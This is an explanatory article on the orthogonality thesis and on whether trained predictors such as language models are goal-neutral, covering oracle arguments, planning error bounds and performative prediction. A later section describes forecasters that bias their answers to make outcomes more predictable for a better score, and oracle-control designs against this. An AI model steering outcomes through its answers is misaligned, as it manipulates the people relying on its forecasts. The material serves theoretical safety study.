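# Inherited dispositions in trained predictors and what they show about the orthogonality thesis

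## The orthogonality thesis and the argument from a neutral predictor

The orthogonality thesis is the claim, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI), that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so that a highly intelligent agent could pursue almost any goal, such as promoting human welfare, calculating the digits of pi, or making as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated it under that name in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and it has since served as a premise in arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity. Those arguments use it mainly to reject the inference that a highly intelligent machine will also be benevolent.

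One argument for the orthogonality thesis starts with a system that predicts the consequences of any action and favours none of them. A simpler component with a goal could use these predictions to choose the available action that best serves that goal. Together, the two would form a capable agent. Because the predictions do not depend on the goal, the same construction would work for any other goal.

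When philosophers first argued this way, the forecaster was a thought experiment. Developers now train large language models, the systems behind today's AI assistants, to predict text that people wrote, and these models acquire tendencies from both the text and the training. These tendencies may count against the orthogonality thesis itself or only against one way of arguing for it. Which one depends on how the thesis is defined, because people have used the name for several different claims.

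### Intelligence and final goals

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of two neighbours who learn carpentry, one because they need a table and the other because they enjoy the work. Carpentry is something like a final goal only for the second neighbour.

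What counts as having a goal is less obvious for machines. In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong admits that a rigorous definition is hard to give and uses an informal test, under which an agent has a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If a machine ends up making ice cream whatever its circumstances, then making ice cream is one of its goals.

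"Intelligence" has a narrow meaning in this debate. Bostrom uses it for skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. Armstrong thinks "efficiency" would be a better word, since all that matters is whether the agent achieves its goals across varied situations. Neither definition includes wisdom or moral insight. Bostrom illustrates this with a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way except when they fall on a future Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a pinprick next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still be excellent at planning how to satisfy it.

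Under these definitions, Bostrom's thesis is that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have "more or less any final goal". On a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, nearly every point would represent a possible agent.

The thesis fits with David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and have no motivation to act on any of them. But Bostrom does not base the thesis on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

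The phrase "more or less" covers some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong says outright that the thesis, "taken literally, is false", so he excludes two groups of goals. The first group is too complex to use. An agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or twenty years to consult, cannot function as an intelligent being on any reasonable scale. The second group refers to the agent's own intelligence, either directly, like the wish to be much less efficient, or indirectly, like the wish to impress people who want the agent to be less efficient. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents "can exist having more or less any final goals" outside those two groups.

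Armstrong also drops the suggestion in Bostrom's "freely vary" that an agent could exchange one goal for another and keep its intelligence. His thesis concerns only which agents are possible. Since anyone can make an agent less intelligent, the thesis needs defending only for highly intelligent agents.

### Four claims under one name

The basic form of the orthogonality thesis is the existence claim that, for almost any final goal, some highly intelligent agent with that goal could exist. For example, a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, whether or not anyone ever makes one. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference article on the AI Alignment Forum, calls this the weak form. Making paperclips is a tractable goal, so at least one possible agent design would pursue it. The word "tractable" excludes goals that no one could successfully pursue, such as making the number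 of apples on a table both even and odd.

Armstrong supports the existence claim with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it is given. Because no computer could run AIXI, he then imagines such an agent using its unlimited resources to design the best machine for its purposes that could physically exist. If the agent could succeed, that machine is possible even if its designer could never exist.

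Yudkowsky's strong form goes much further, claiming that having a given goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it. In his example, aliens offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip that people make. People would have no special trouble with the job. They would need to work out how many paperclips a given policy would produce and search for a policy with a high number, and they would still remember to harvest food in the meantime. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake faces the same two problems. According to the strong form, it can solve them at least as well as someone of equal ability who does it for the money, and it doesn't need a twisted or inefficient mind to do so.

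This could turn out to be false, and Yudkowsky describes how. Perhaps an agent could keep wanting paperclips only if some defect stopped it from noticing how pointless they are, and that defect might also limit its general intelligence. A superintelligence that made paperclips for pay would have no such defect and could be far more capable. If an agent had unusual trouble keeping an odd goal, or designing successors that share it, Yudkowsky would count that as evidence against the strong form. A defender could not dismiss the trouble as part of the difficulty of making paperclips.

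In an exchange with Paul Christiano (2015) on the website Arbital, Yudkowsky proposed that the loss of efficiency could count as none if a paperclip maximiser were, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equal resources. Christiano, also a researcher on AI alignment, had taken the claim to be stricter, with the gap shrinking towards zero as systems grow more sophisticated. Yudkowsky was 99% confident in his version. Christiano thought that much too high even for a paperclip maximiser allowed to be half as efficient, though he would then have called the claim very likely. The only argument he found robust was about agents with unlimited computing power, so it has no bearing on efficiency. Unlike most people, he thought that if orthogonality failed for some goal, human values were a likelier case than paperclips.

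Christiano also estimated the effect of a 5% handicap by imagining a race between two projects, where each project's productivity varies at random, typically by a factor of two in either direction. The handicapped project would still win about 48% of the time. A small handicap would therefore leave most of the thesis's practical meaning intact, though a thousandfold handicap would not. The existence claim would hold in either case.

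A third claim, the buildability claim, is that people could use the methods they have to build a highly intelligent agent with almost any goal. If it is true, a laboratory that set out to make a superintelligent paperclip maximiser or a superintelligent nurse could do so. This does not follow from the existence claim. Suppose the only workable route to superintelligence were to copy the brains of clever people into computers and enhance the copies. Every superintelligence would then begin with human motives. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser would still be possible, but people would have no way to build one.

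Bostrom made the same distinction in a footnote, where he noted that a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible without being easy to produce in practice. He also thought that a digital mind copied from a human brain might keep some of its human motives after others had made it superintelligent, and he listed such inheritance among the ways to predict what particular machines will want. He did expect that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values and dispositions. This is a forecast about engineering, and the claim that such combinations can exist does not depend on it.

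Armstrong distinguishes agents that "can exist" from agents that people could build, and says his arguments make the thesis more likely for buildable agents but don't prove it. For those agents he defends the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains an agent's goals very little. He names two ways this claim could fail. Under convergence, every superintelligence designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. Under incompleteness, there would be large categories of goals that no such superintelligence could have. He finds convergence very unlikely and incompleteness somewhat less unlikely. *Orthogonality*, written when language models were already in wide use, explicitly concedes that any given method of growing an AI makes some preferences easier to instil than others.

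The fourth claim, which usually goes unstated, is the separation assumption that the same capable component can serve any goal attached to it. A route planner works this way. It uses the same map and search procedure to direct one driver to a hospital and another to a casino, and only the destination changes. If minds are like that, their makers can build the capable component first and choose its goal afterwards.

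The existence claim is that for every goal there is a possible agent that pursues it. The separation assumption is that a single component works for every goal. The existence claim does not imply the separation assumption, because different goals might need different components. Yudkowsky explicitly states the thesis as an existence claim, that "there exists at least one possible agent" for a given goal, and he does not require every design to suit every goal. He gives the counterexample of AIXI-tl, a computable relative of AIXI whose goals can only be functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. Nobody could easily rework it to have a goal about how many large diamonds there are in the world. This limit on AIXI-tl does not contradict the existence claim, because some other design might be able to have that goal.

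Yet people do use the name to mean that a system's values are separate from its other parts. *orthogonality is expensive*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum of an argument by a researcher who writes as Beren, starts from the assumption that an intelligent system divides into a model of the world, a set of values and a planner. Many trained systems do not divide this way. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and reward, and a common kind produces an agent that has learned directly which action to take, with no separate model of the world that could be reused for a new goal. If the reward changes, what the agent has learned may be of little use. Such agents are popular because they act after a single pass of computation, where a planner must search, and because they need not learn anything about the world that has no bearing on their reward. Beren concludes that full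 generality requires extra resources and that designs will differ in how much they devote to it.

A reader of that summary objected that the thesis, properly stated, has "the quantifiers the other way around", which is Yudkowsky's point. A second reader replied that the existence claim alone is nearly trivial and that arguments about AI risk commonly rely on something closer to separation. Both have a point. Beren's evidence is about what particular trained agents can be repurposed to do, so it bears on separation and cost but not on existence. However, an argument may well depend on a premise stronger than the thesis it is named after, and the argument from prediction shows how this happens.

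### The oracle argument

Armstrong gives the standard form of that argument. By "oracle" he means a superintelligent system that only answers questions, and answers them accurately, including questions about what would follow from a policy or a decision. The argument goes as follows.

1. Suppose that people could build an oracle.
2. Suppose that they could also build an AI of merely human ability with some goal G.
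3. Connect the two. The human-level AI considers the actions open to it and asks the oracle what would result from each.
4. The human-level AI takes the action whose result is best by the standard of G.
5. The pair now acts for the sake of G with superhuman foresight. It is a superintelligent agent with goal G.

The steps don't depend on which goal G is, so the conclusion covers every goal that a human-level AI could have. Armstrong thinks this range is very wide. In some designs, the goal is a separate mathematical function that a programmer can replace. Even in other designs, he argues, an AI could presumably share any motive that some human has had, and human motives range from those of saints to those of serial killers.

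Armstrong mainly uses the argument in reverse. Anyone who thinks that superintelligent agents cannot have goal G must deny either that an oracle is possible or that it could be connected to a modest agent with that goal. He finds both denials hard to believe. Any superintelligence must be able to foresee the consequences of its actions, whatever its goal. If only agents with certain goals could have this ability, an agent could lose it by changing its goal, which would be very odd. Armstrong also lists other claims that he thinks anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must accept.

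Earlier in his paper, he gives a purely theoretical version of the same arrangement, in which a computer outside the universe, with unlimited power and a good grasp of physics, predicts the future course of events and advises an obedient agent inside. *Orthogonality* makes a related argument without a second machine. If a mind could work out how to manufacture tiny titanium cubes when paid enough, then another mind is possible in which the same calculations steer its actions directly, without payment. In both arguments, the goal changes while the knowledge of what leads to what stays the same.

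The oracle is one kind of predictor, a system that gives probabilities for what comes next or for what would follow from an action. The wrapper is the added part that holds a goal, queries the predictor and chooses actions. In Armstrong's argument, the human-level AI is the wrapper. The argument works only if the predictor is goal-neutral, which means, roughly, that it serves every goal attached to it equally well, apart from differences in how hard the goals are. If the oracle gave excellent forecasts to a wrapper whose goal was to cure malaria and poor ones to a wrapper whose goal was to make paperclips, the oracle and the paperclip wrapper together would not be superintelligent, and step 5 would fail for that goal.

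Armstrong builds neutrality into his definition of an oracle instead of arguing for it. An oracle answers accurately, and an accurate answer about the consequences of an action is the same whoever receives it. The definition therefore includes the separation assumption. If someone can build such an oracle, existence follows, and so does buildability for every goal that a wrapper can hold. An unusual goal then adds only the difficulty of making a different wrapper. The argument therefore depends on whether a real method of making predictors produces one that fits the definition.

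### Predictors that come from training

The predictors that developers can actually make are language models. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how they are made. In pre-training, the model receives the opening of a document, such as a news article, a piece of code or a web forum conversation, and learns to predict what comes next. The result is a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Predicting text well takes a great deal of knowledge. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, a model needs something like long multiplication, and to continue many different chess games, it needs the rules of chess. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant or an agent by adjusting it so that its replies in conversation better match what they want.

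Much of the text a base model learns to continue is by or about people, so the model also learns to predict people. Given half a story about two colleagues who want the same job, it has to continue in a way that fits what each knows and wants. Marks and colleagues use the term "persona" for a character that a model has learned to simulate this way.

In 2022 the pseudonymous author janus drew a general conclusion from this ability and called it the prediction orthogonality thesis. According to the thesis, a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objectives and any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. Skill has no lower limit, since a strong predictor can imitate a bad chess player as well as a good one. "Orthogonality" here means that the model's predictions need not favor the interests of the agent it is predicting. A model can continue an ambitious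 villain's story to his triumph or his ruin, depending on which the text so far makes more likely.

Janus presents the thesis as a corollary of two premises. The first is the ordinary orthogonality thesis, that agents can have any combination of intelligence and goal, and the second is that agents are in principle predictable. If an agent with goal G is possible, and a good enough predictor can predict any possible agent, then such a predictor can produce that agent's behaviour.

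Armstrong argues from a neutral predictor to the orthogonality thesis, while Janus argues from the orthogonality thesis to a predictor that can play any agent, so it would be circular to offer the prediction orthogonality thesis as independent support for the ordinary one. If the prediction orthogonality thesis holds for real language models, then the goal of an AI system depends on what its makers ask the model to predict, and the wrapper may be no more than a passage of text that describes an agent and its aims. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of how to use predictors safely, judges the prediction orthogonality thesis to be basically right and takes that as a reason to think that people can steer predictors effectively.

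A base model differs from Armstrong's oracle in two ways. First, an oracle gives true answers, whereas a base model gives likely continuations, and the likely continuation of a question on a web forum is often a wrong answer. A user who wants the truth has to supply a text whose most probable continuation is the truth. Second, a base model may not simulate agents with different goals equally well or equally readily, as goal-neutrality requires. Janus's thesis is only about the range of agents that a predictor *can* represent. It leaves open whether the model plays a cold-blooded planner as ably as a conscientious one, and whether it tends to drift from one towards the other.

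### If the predictor is not neutral

An inherited disposition is a systematic tendency that a predictor has because of its training data or training process. For example, a predictor that had learned from many novels that ruthless schemes end badly might underestimate a ruthless plan's chance of success, but not that of an equally sound kindly plan. A wrapper with a ruthless goal would then get less accurate forecasts than a wrapper with a kind one. This bias would make the predictor a better component for some goals than for others, even if no one had given the predictor a goal of its own.

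If training produces a predictor that is not neutral, then on the in-principle reading its inherited dispositions are evidence against the existence claim. On this reading, a system becomes highly intelligent by absorbing knowledge, it absorbs values along with that knowledge, and the failure to separate the two shows something about what intelligence is. Heylighen (2026), for example, argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models absorb human values together with human knowledge, and that the orthogonality thesis therefore does not apply to them.

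On the practical reading, the same dispositions are evidence only against the separation assumption and against the claim that agents with chosen goals are easy to build. A predictor that serves some goals badly is one of many possible components, and its defects come from the method that produced it. Someone who takes this view can accept that developers have no neutral predictor, and even that they will never get one with their methods, and still hold that a highly intelligent agent with almost any goal could exist.

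## How a predictor and a planner make an agent, and what neutrality requires

Armstrong's construction attaches an oracle to an agent with goal G and assumes that the oracle's answers are correct. Real predictors make mistakes, so whether the construction works with one depends on how wrong forecasts lead to bad choices, and on whether these errors hinder some goals more than others.

### The guarantee for accurate forecasts

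For each available action, the predictor gives the probability p(outcome | action) of each possible outcome. The wrapper has a utility function U, which scores every outcome from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. It calculates each action's expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' scores weighted by their probabilities, and takes the action with the highest. If all that matters is whether a vaccine works, U is 1 when it works and 0 when it doesn't, so a research plan's expected utility is its forecast chance of success. To give the agent a different goal, a programmer replaces U and leaves p unchanged.

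Developers already build agents like this. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that use language models to predict their surroundings, describes one called WebDreamer. WebDreamer prompts a language model to simulate the outcome of each candidate action, then takes the action with the best simulated outcome.

How well such an agent does depends on how far the forecasts are from the truth. A standard measure of this gap is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasts give to the same event. If the forecast for every action is within ε of the truth, the expected utility that the wrapper computes for each action is also within ε of its true value, because U lies between 0 and 1.

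The agent can still choose the wrong action, but only if that action's true value is close to the best action's. Suppose each forecast is within ε = 0.05 of the true value, and the best action has a true value of 0.80. Its forecast value is then at least 0.75. The wrapper will choose another action only if that action's forecast value is also at least 0.75, so its true value is at least 0.70. The agent therefore loses at most 0.10, or 2ε in general, because the forecast can be too low by ε for the best action and too high by ε for another.

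The derivation uses only the range of U, so the same limit holds for every goal. The derivation also compares the agent's action with the best available action for that goal, so the difficulty of a goal does not count against the predictor. A predictor that is uniformly accurate, meaning accurate for every action, is therefore goal-neutral to within 2ε.

A single goal requires much less accuracy, since the wrapper only has to rank the actions correctly. If a predictor overstated every action's chance of success by 0.2, it would be badly inaccurate, but the wrapper would still choose the best action.

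### Plans with many steps

Most goals take more than one action. Suppose the predictor forecasts one step at a time, and each forecast is within ε of the truth in every situation that could arise. Over H steps, these errors can add up to as much as Hε in the forecast for the whole course of events, so by the same reasoning as before the agent loses at most 2Hε. With an error of 1% per step and 50 steps, this bound is 2 × 50 × 0.01 = 1. It then guarantees nothing, because utility runs from 0 to 1 and no agent could lose more than 1.

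In reinforcement learning, results of this kind are called simulation lemmas. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version, originally due to Kearns and Singh, for agents that value later rewards less than earlier ones. The relevant error in that version is the model's average error over the situations it predicts a plan would reach, so a model can be quite wrong about the Arctic without misjudging a plan that doesn't involve going there.

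The bound of 2Hε is simple but loose when errors are large. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives the tightest possible bound for discounted rewards and shows that the usual one is its linear approximation for small errors. The bound for the 50-step plan can be tightened in a similar way. A one-step forecast within 0.01 of the truth agrees with it, in effect, at least 99% of the time, so all 50 steps agree at least 0.99^50 of the time, or about 60.5%. The forecast value of a plan is then off by at most 0.395, and the agent loses at most 0.79. This does guarantee something, but an agent could still choose a plan worth 0.21 over one worth 1.

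These are worst cases. Errors often cancel out, and a wrapper can query the predictor again after each step instead of fixing the whole plan at the start. Long plans are still a problem in practice, and the WebDreamer paper reports that the system performs worse as the horizon grows.

### Average accuracy is not accuracy for every action

The guarantee requires a small error for every action, but training lowers the average error over the examples in the data. Rare cases contribute little to that average, so their errors can remain large.

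Suppose the data contain 100 equally common types of action. After training, the predictor gives the exact success rate for 98 of them and is off by 0.4 on the other two, so its mean error is only 0.008. But one of those two is the best action for goal A, which succeeds 90% of the time and is predicted to succeed 50% of the time. The next best action succeeds 60% of the time, as predicted. A planner with goal A therefore chooses the 60% action and lowers its chance of success by 0.3. A planner with goal B loses nothing, because it needs only actions from the 98.

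The predictor has no goal of its own, and its average error is tiny, but it serves B perfectly and A badly. Using the average error in the formula would wrongly suggest a loss of at most 0.016. The formula should use the largest error, 0.4, which allows a loss of up to 0.8.

Overestimates can do more damage than underestimates, because a planner picks the action with the highest forecast. Suppose the other badly forecast action actually succeeds 30% of the time but the predictor forecasts 70%. If that action is available, the planner with goal A will choose it and lose 0.6. The more actions a planner compares, the more likely it is that one has a forecast that is much too high.

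The mean error can be low even when errors on rare actions are large. An action type that makes up a fraction f of the data adds only f times its error to the mean, so a mean error of m allows an error of up to m/f on that type. With a mean of 0.008, an action type that makes up 1% of the data could be off by 0.8. For one that makes up less than 0.8%, the mean doesn't rule out even the maximum error of 1. If the best actions for some goal seldom appear in the data, a good average score gives little assurance that the predictor is accurate about them.

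Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in systems that learn a model of their environment and use it to plan. The model is trained to give high probability to what happens next, but the planner uses it to earn reward, and a model that predicts better can fail to earn more reward. They compared 1,000 models of a task in which a cart balances a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Models that were more accurate on data from expert performances tended to earn more reward, but accuracy on data from across the whole range of possible states had no clear relationship with reward.

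They then took a pole-balancing model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make the planner do worse without making the predictions worse. The reward fell to 98, and the model's predictive score rose slightly. Because they searched for this model on purpose, the experiment is little evidence of how often ordinary training produces one like it. It does prove that a predictor can become much less useful to a planner while its average score stays the same.

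As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight in training to situations near the best course of action for the task. This helped when data were scarce. It may be sensible engineering, but it requires someone to know the best course already, and it makes the model less neutral by improving its accuracy where one particular goal needs it.

Later work supports the distinction. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) separates errors that are relevant to a planner's decisions from errors that aren't, and finds that planning quality depends on the relevant ones. In one test, the researchers added noise to a single variable that the planner needed to identify which of its possible goals was active. Of 240 attempts, 197 succeeded, 35 ended in a hazard, and 8 ran out of time. The model's total error did not distinguish the failed attempts from the successful ones.

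*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested three versions of one model on distant goals in a simulated environment, and found that the version with the least accurate one-step predictions gave by far the best plans. The versions' one-step errors, relative to a forecast that nothing will move, were 0.829, 0.410 and 0.116, and the planner reached 80%, 14% and 26% of its goals respectively. Three versions on one task are thin evidence, and the versions also differed in how much of the past they took into account. A follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), traced the failures to the planner's objective and concluded that the model itself lacked nothing. If so, the problem was in the wrapper rather than the predictor. A planner may need its goal in a particular form before it can use what even a good predictor has learned.

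### What one predictor for every goal costs

None of this rules out a neutral predictor. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) worked out how much data an agent needs to prepare for every goal. In their setting, the agent first explores an environment with no reward. It then receives any number of reward functions and has to plan well for each without collecting more data.

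Jin and colleagues' algorithm learns how to reach every state it has a reasonable chance of reaching, uses what it has learned to gather data, and estimates from that data where each action leads. It can ignore states that are almost impossible to reach, because they hardly affect the outcome whatever the reward. With S states, A actions and an allowed loss of ε, the number of practice runs grows as S²A/ε², multiplied by some power of the number of steps per run. For a single reward known in advance, it grows only as SA/ε², again with a factor for the number of steps. Jin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid the extra factor of S in the worst case. In an environment with 1,000 states, preparing for every goal could therefore take on the order of a thousand times as much data as preparing for one.

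This burden comes from the separation assumption. It is not evidence against the existence claim or the no-extra-cost claim, because someone who wants an agent with one particular goal, however odd, doesn't have to bear it. The calculation also assumes that the environment is small enough for its states to be listed and that the explorer is trying to cover them. The people who wrote language models' training text were not trying to do that.

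A weaker kind of neutrality is easier to achieve. *Omnipredictors* (2021) proposes training a single predictor that can later serve a whole family of loss functions, which measure how bad each mistake is. For example, a farmer and a wedding planner can use the same rain forecast, each with their own threshold for acting on it. For each loss function in the family, a simple rule turns the prediction into a decision, and the result is on average almost as good as the best rule in some comparison class. If every rule in that class does badly for some goal, the omnipredictor may do badly too. Also, the farmer's decision doesn't affect the rain, whereas an agent's planner needs predictions of what its own actions will cause.

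The 2ε bound starts with an accurate predictor and arrives at an agent that can pursue any goal. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and two colleagues at Google DeepMind work in the other direction, proving that if an agent is good at enough goals, its behaviour contains an accurate predictor.

Their agent takes any goal as an instruction and responds with actions. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. The agent's chance of achieving each goal only has to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

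The proof relies on the agent's choices between two options. Suppose an investigator wants to know how often action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. The investigator sets a goal that the agent can satisfy in either of two ways. Both require trying a in s a total of n times, but the first requires at most k of the tries to lead to s′, and the second requires more than k. The agent's first move commits it to one option, and a competent agent will usually choose the likelier one. As k rises, the agent switches from the second option to the first, and the value of k at the switch is roughly the number of tries that lead to s′. Dividing this by n gives an estimate of the probability. The investigator can repeat this for every state and action to reconstruct the environment from the agent's choices alone.

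If the true probability is P, the estimate is off by at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). If P is 0.5, the error is at most 0.075 for an agent with δ = 0.1 that can handle goals of depth 101. A much weaker agent, with δ = 0.9, is about as accurate if it can handle a depth of 1,001. The bound is far less informative about rare events. If P is 0.001, the first agent's estimate could be off by 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability, so a broadly competent agent can know little about rare events.

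The main result depends on the agent pursuing deeper goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not encode any model, because it can behave perfectly whatever the probability in question is. They tested the main result in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the reconstructed model was still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents mastered deeper goals.

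The original proof assumes that the agent can see the full state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and shows that less general agents also contain a model. The model an investigator can recover is less accurate when the agent randomises.

Competence at a small set of simple goals is enough to determine the model, and Richens and colleagues point out that an accurate model can in principle guide plans for any well-defined objective. An agent that is good at a wide range of long tasks must therefore have knowledge that is useful for other tasks too. This supports the separation assumption, but only by showing that the agent has the necessary information. The theorem does not show that the agent uses the model to plan, or that an engineer could detach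 the model from the rest of the agent. It doesn't apply to a specialist that is good at a single goal. A recovered model also may not be accurate enough for long plans. If each of its one-step forecasts were within 0.075 of the truth, 2Hε would already exceed 1 at seven steps.

### Forecasts that change what they describe

So far, the truth has been fixed regardless of the forecast, but some forecasts affect the outcomes they predict. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses the term "performative prediction" for cases where making a prediction can change reality, for instance by making the prediction come true.

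Suppose a bank's depositors read a daily forecast of the probability of a run on the bank. If the forecast is below 0.5, most of them stay calm, and the probability of a run is 0.1. If it is 0.5 or higher, many hurry to withdraw their money, and the probability is 0.9. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are therefore both accurate. They also have the same expected score under the usual scoring rules, since in each case the less likely outcome has a 10% chance of happening. Training for accuracy gives no reason to prefer either forecast, even though the forecast of 0.9 will probably ruin the bank.

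The 2ε guarantee does not cover this case, because it assumes that the predictor's answer does not affect the truth. Here a predictor with zero error can still favour a goal. Answering 0.1 helps the depositors, while answering 0.9 helps a speculator who has bet on the bank's collapse.

This matters less for the basic construction than it may seem. A wrapper's query about what would follow from an action already fixes that action. If only the wrapper receives the forecast, and the forecast affects only which action the wrapper takes, then the forecast has no other way to influence the outcome. The difficulty returns when people read the forecasts, or when a plan has later steps that depend on later forecasts. Both are likely for an agent that operates among people over any length of time.

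*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) recounts economist Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 argument that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In 1954 other economists proved that accurate public forecasts can exist even when they influence events. The 2025 paper shows that an efficient method can always find forecasts that pass strict tests of calibration, such as whether events forecast at 30% happen about 30% of the time. It also notes that such forecasts are not always desirable, and the forecast that ruins the bank is one example.

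A predictor that tries to maximise its score may prefer some accurate forecasts to others, or may abandon accuracy altogether. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank run for which 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate forecasts. If the penalty is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, the expected penalty is 0.24 for a forecast of 0.6 and 0.09 for either of the others, so a score-maximising predictor would prefer a more predictable world.

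Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that the best-scoring forecast is generally not an accurate one. Suppose, for example, that announcing a probability p makes the true probability 0.1 + 0.8p. The only accurate forecast is 0.5, with an expected penalty of 0.25. If the predictor announces 0 instead, the true probability becomes 0.1, and the expected penalty falls to 0.1 because the inaccurate forecast has made the outcome more predictable. In their simple simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. For forecasts with two possible outcomes and limited influence, they found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accuracy as one likes. They proved that this is impossible with three or more outcomes.

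Their results are about a forecaster that knows its own influence and exploits it. Ordinary training on a fixed collection of text gives a predictor no reward for exploiting its influence, because the text doesn't change in response to its outputs. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes making this property a requirement. It calls training "consequence-invariant" if it never selects a predictor for the effects its answers have once people use them. Any goal-directed choice then takes place in separate code that surrounds the predictor and that developers can inspect. This removes an incentive to manipulate, but when several answers would each come true if given, the outer code still has to select one.

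An older repair is to ask instead what would happen if nobody ever read the answer. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) shows how to train an oracle to answer this question. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the event, and scores the answer automatically. Otherwise, people read the answer, but the oracle receives no reward. The oracle can earn a reward only when its answer has no influence, so its best policy is to predict what happens in those cases. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant that hides the answer only in the model the oracle uses for planning.

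This picks out a single answer. If a run on the bank would have a probability of 0.3 with no forecast, the oracle answers 0.3. But once the depositors read that, they stay calm, and the true probability is 0.1. Armstrong and O'Rourke's own experiment showed the same error. They trained an oracle to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies, and made each company's profit depend partly on the published prediction. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 once the oracle had predicted 6. The oracle's error fell to zero for hidden answers but stayed well above zero for published ones.

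The method has other limits. Someone must be able to check the answer automatically when it stays hidden. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, doctors would have to try the treatment in those cases. And if people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle will predict a world in which they have read the second's answer.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking an oracle what would happen if nobody learned its answer. People consult an oracle in order to act on what they learn, so such an answer describes the wrong world. He thinks the danger comes from the oracle's freedom to choose among several self-fulfilling answers, because that choice is itself an act. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities fixed in advance by a mathematical rule, which leaves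 it nothing to choose. Under some conditions, the set is the range between the probability if nobody received any information and the self-fulfilling probability that someone would reach by asking repeatedly. However, a wrapper that maximises expected utility needs a single probability for each outcome. Given a range, it needs a further rule, such as assuming the worst value, and whoever writes that rule makes the choice instead of the oracle.

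### Likely plans and good plans

The construction uses the predictor to forecast the consequences of actions, but people more often ask a language model for the plan itself. A predictor can answer that request with perfect accuracy and still give bad advice.

Suppose people who write about some problem recommend one of three plans, and a text predictor has learned exactly how often they recommend each.

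| Plan | How often people write it | How often it works | Share of the plans that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% | 59% |
| B | 25% | 60% | 32% |
| C | 5% | 90% | 9% |

A planner that accurately forecasts the consequences of the three plans chooses plan C, which has the highest success rate. A text predictor that continues the request as a person probably would gives plan A 70% of the time, and its plans succeed 47.5% of the time on average. Its predictions contain no error, because its task was to predict what people write, and people mostly write plan A.

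Asking the predictor for a plan that worked raises the average success rate only to about 51%, even if the predictor handles the request perfectly (last column of the table). Plan A is still the most likely answer, because so many people recommend it that it accounts for most of the successes.

This kind of failure can easily differ from goal to goal. A likely plan will also be a good one if the people who write about the goal mostly recommend good plans, but if the goal appears mostly in thrillers, a likely plan may be one that makes a good story. A predictor can therefore reproduce the habits of the people who wrote its training text even when it predicts the effect of every action correctly.

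A wrapper can avoid much of this by collecting many plans, getting a prediction of each one's consequences, and making the choice itself, but the good plan has to be on its list. If it draws 10 plans from the text predictor, it has a 40% chance of getting plan C, and with 50 plans the chance is 92%. But if people write the best plan only once in 10,000 times, 50 draws will almost certainly miss it, and even 10,000 draws find it only about 63% of the time. The 2ε bound compares the agent with the best action that the wrapper considers, so it does not limit the loss from a poor list. More computation can make up for this, and goals for which good plans are rare need more of it.

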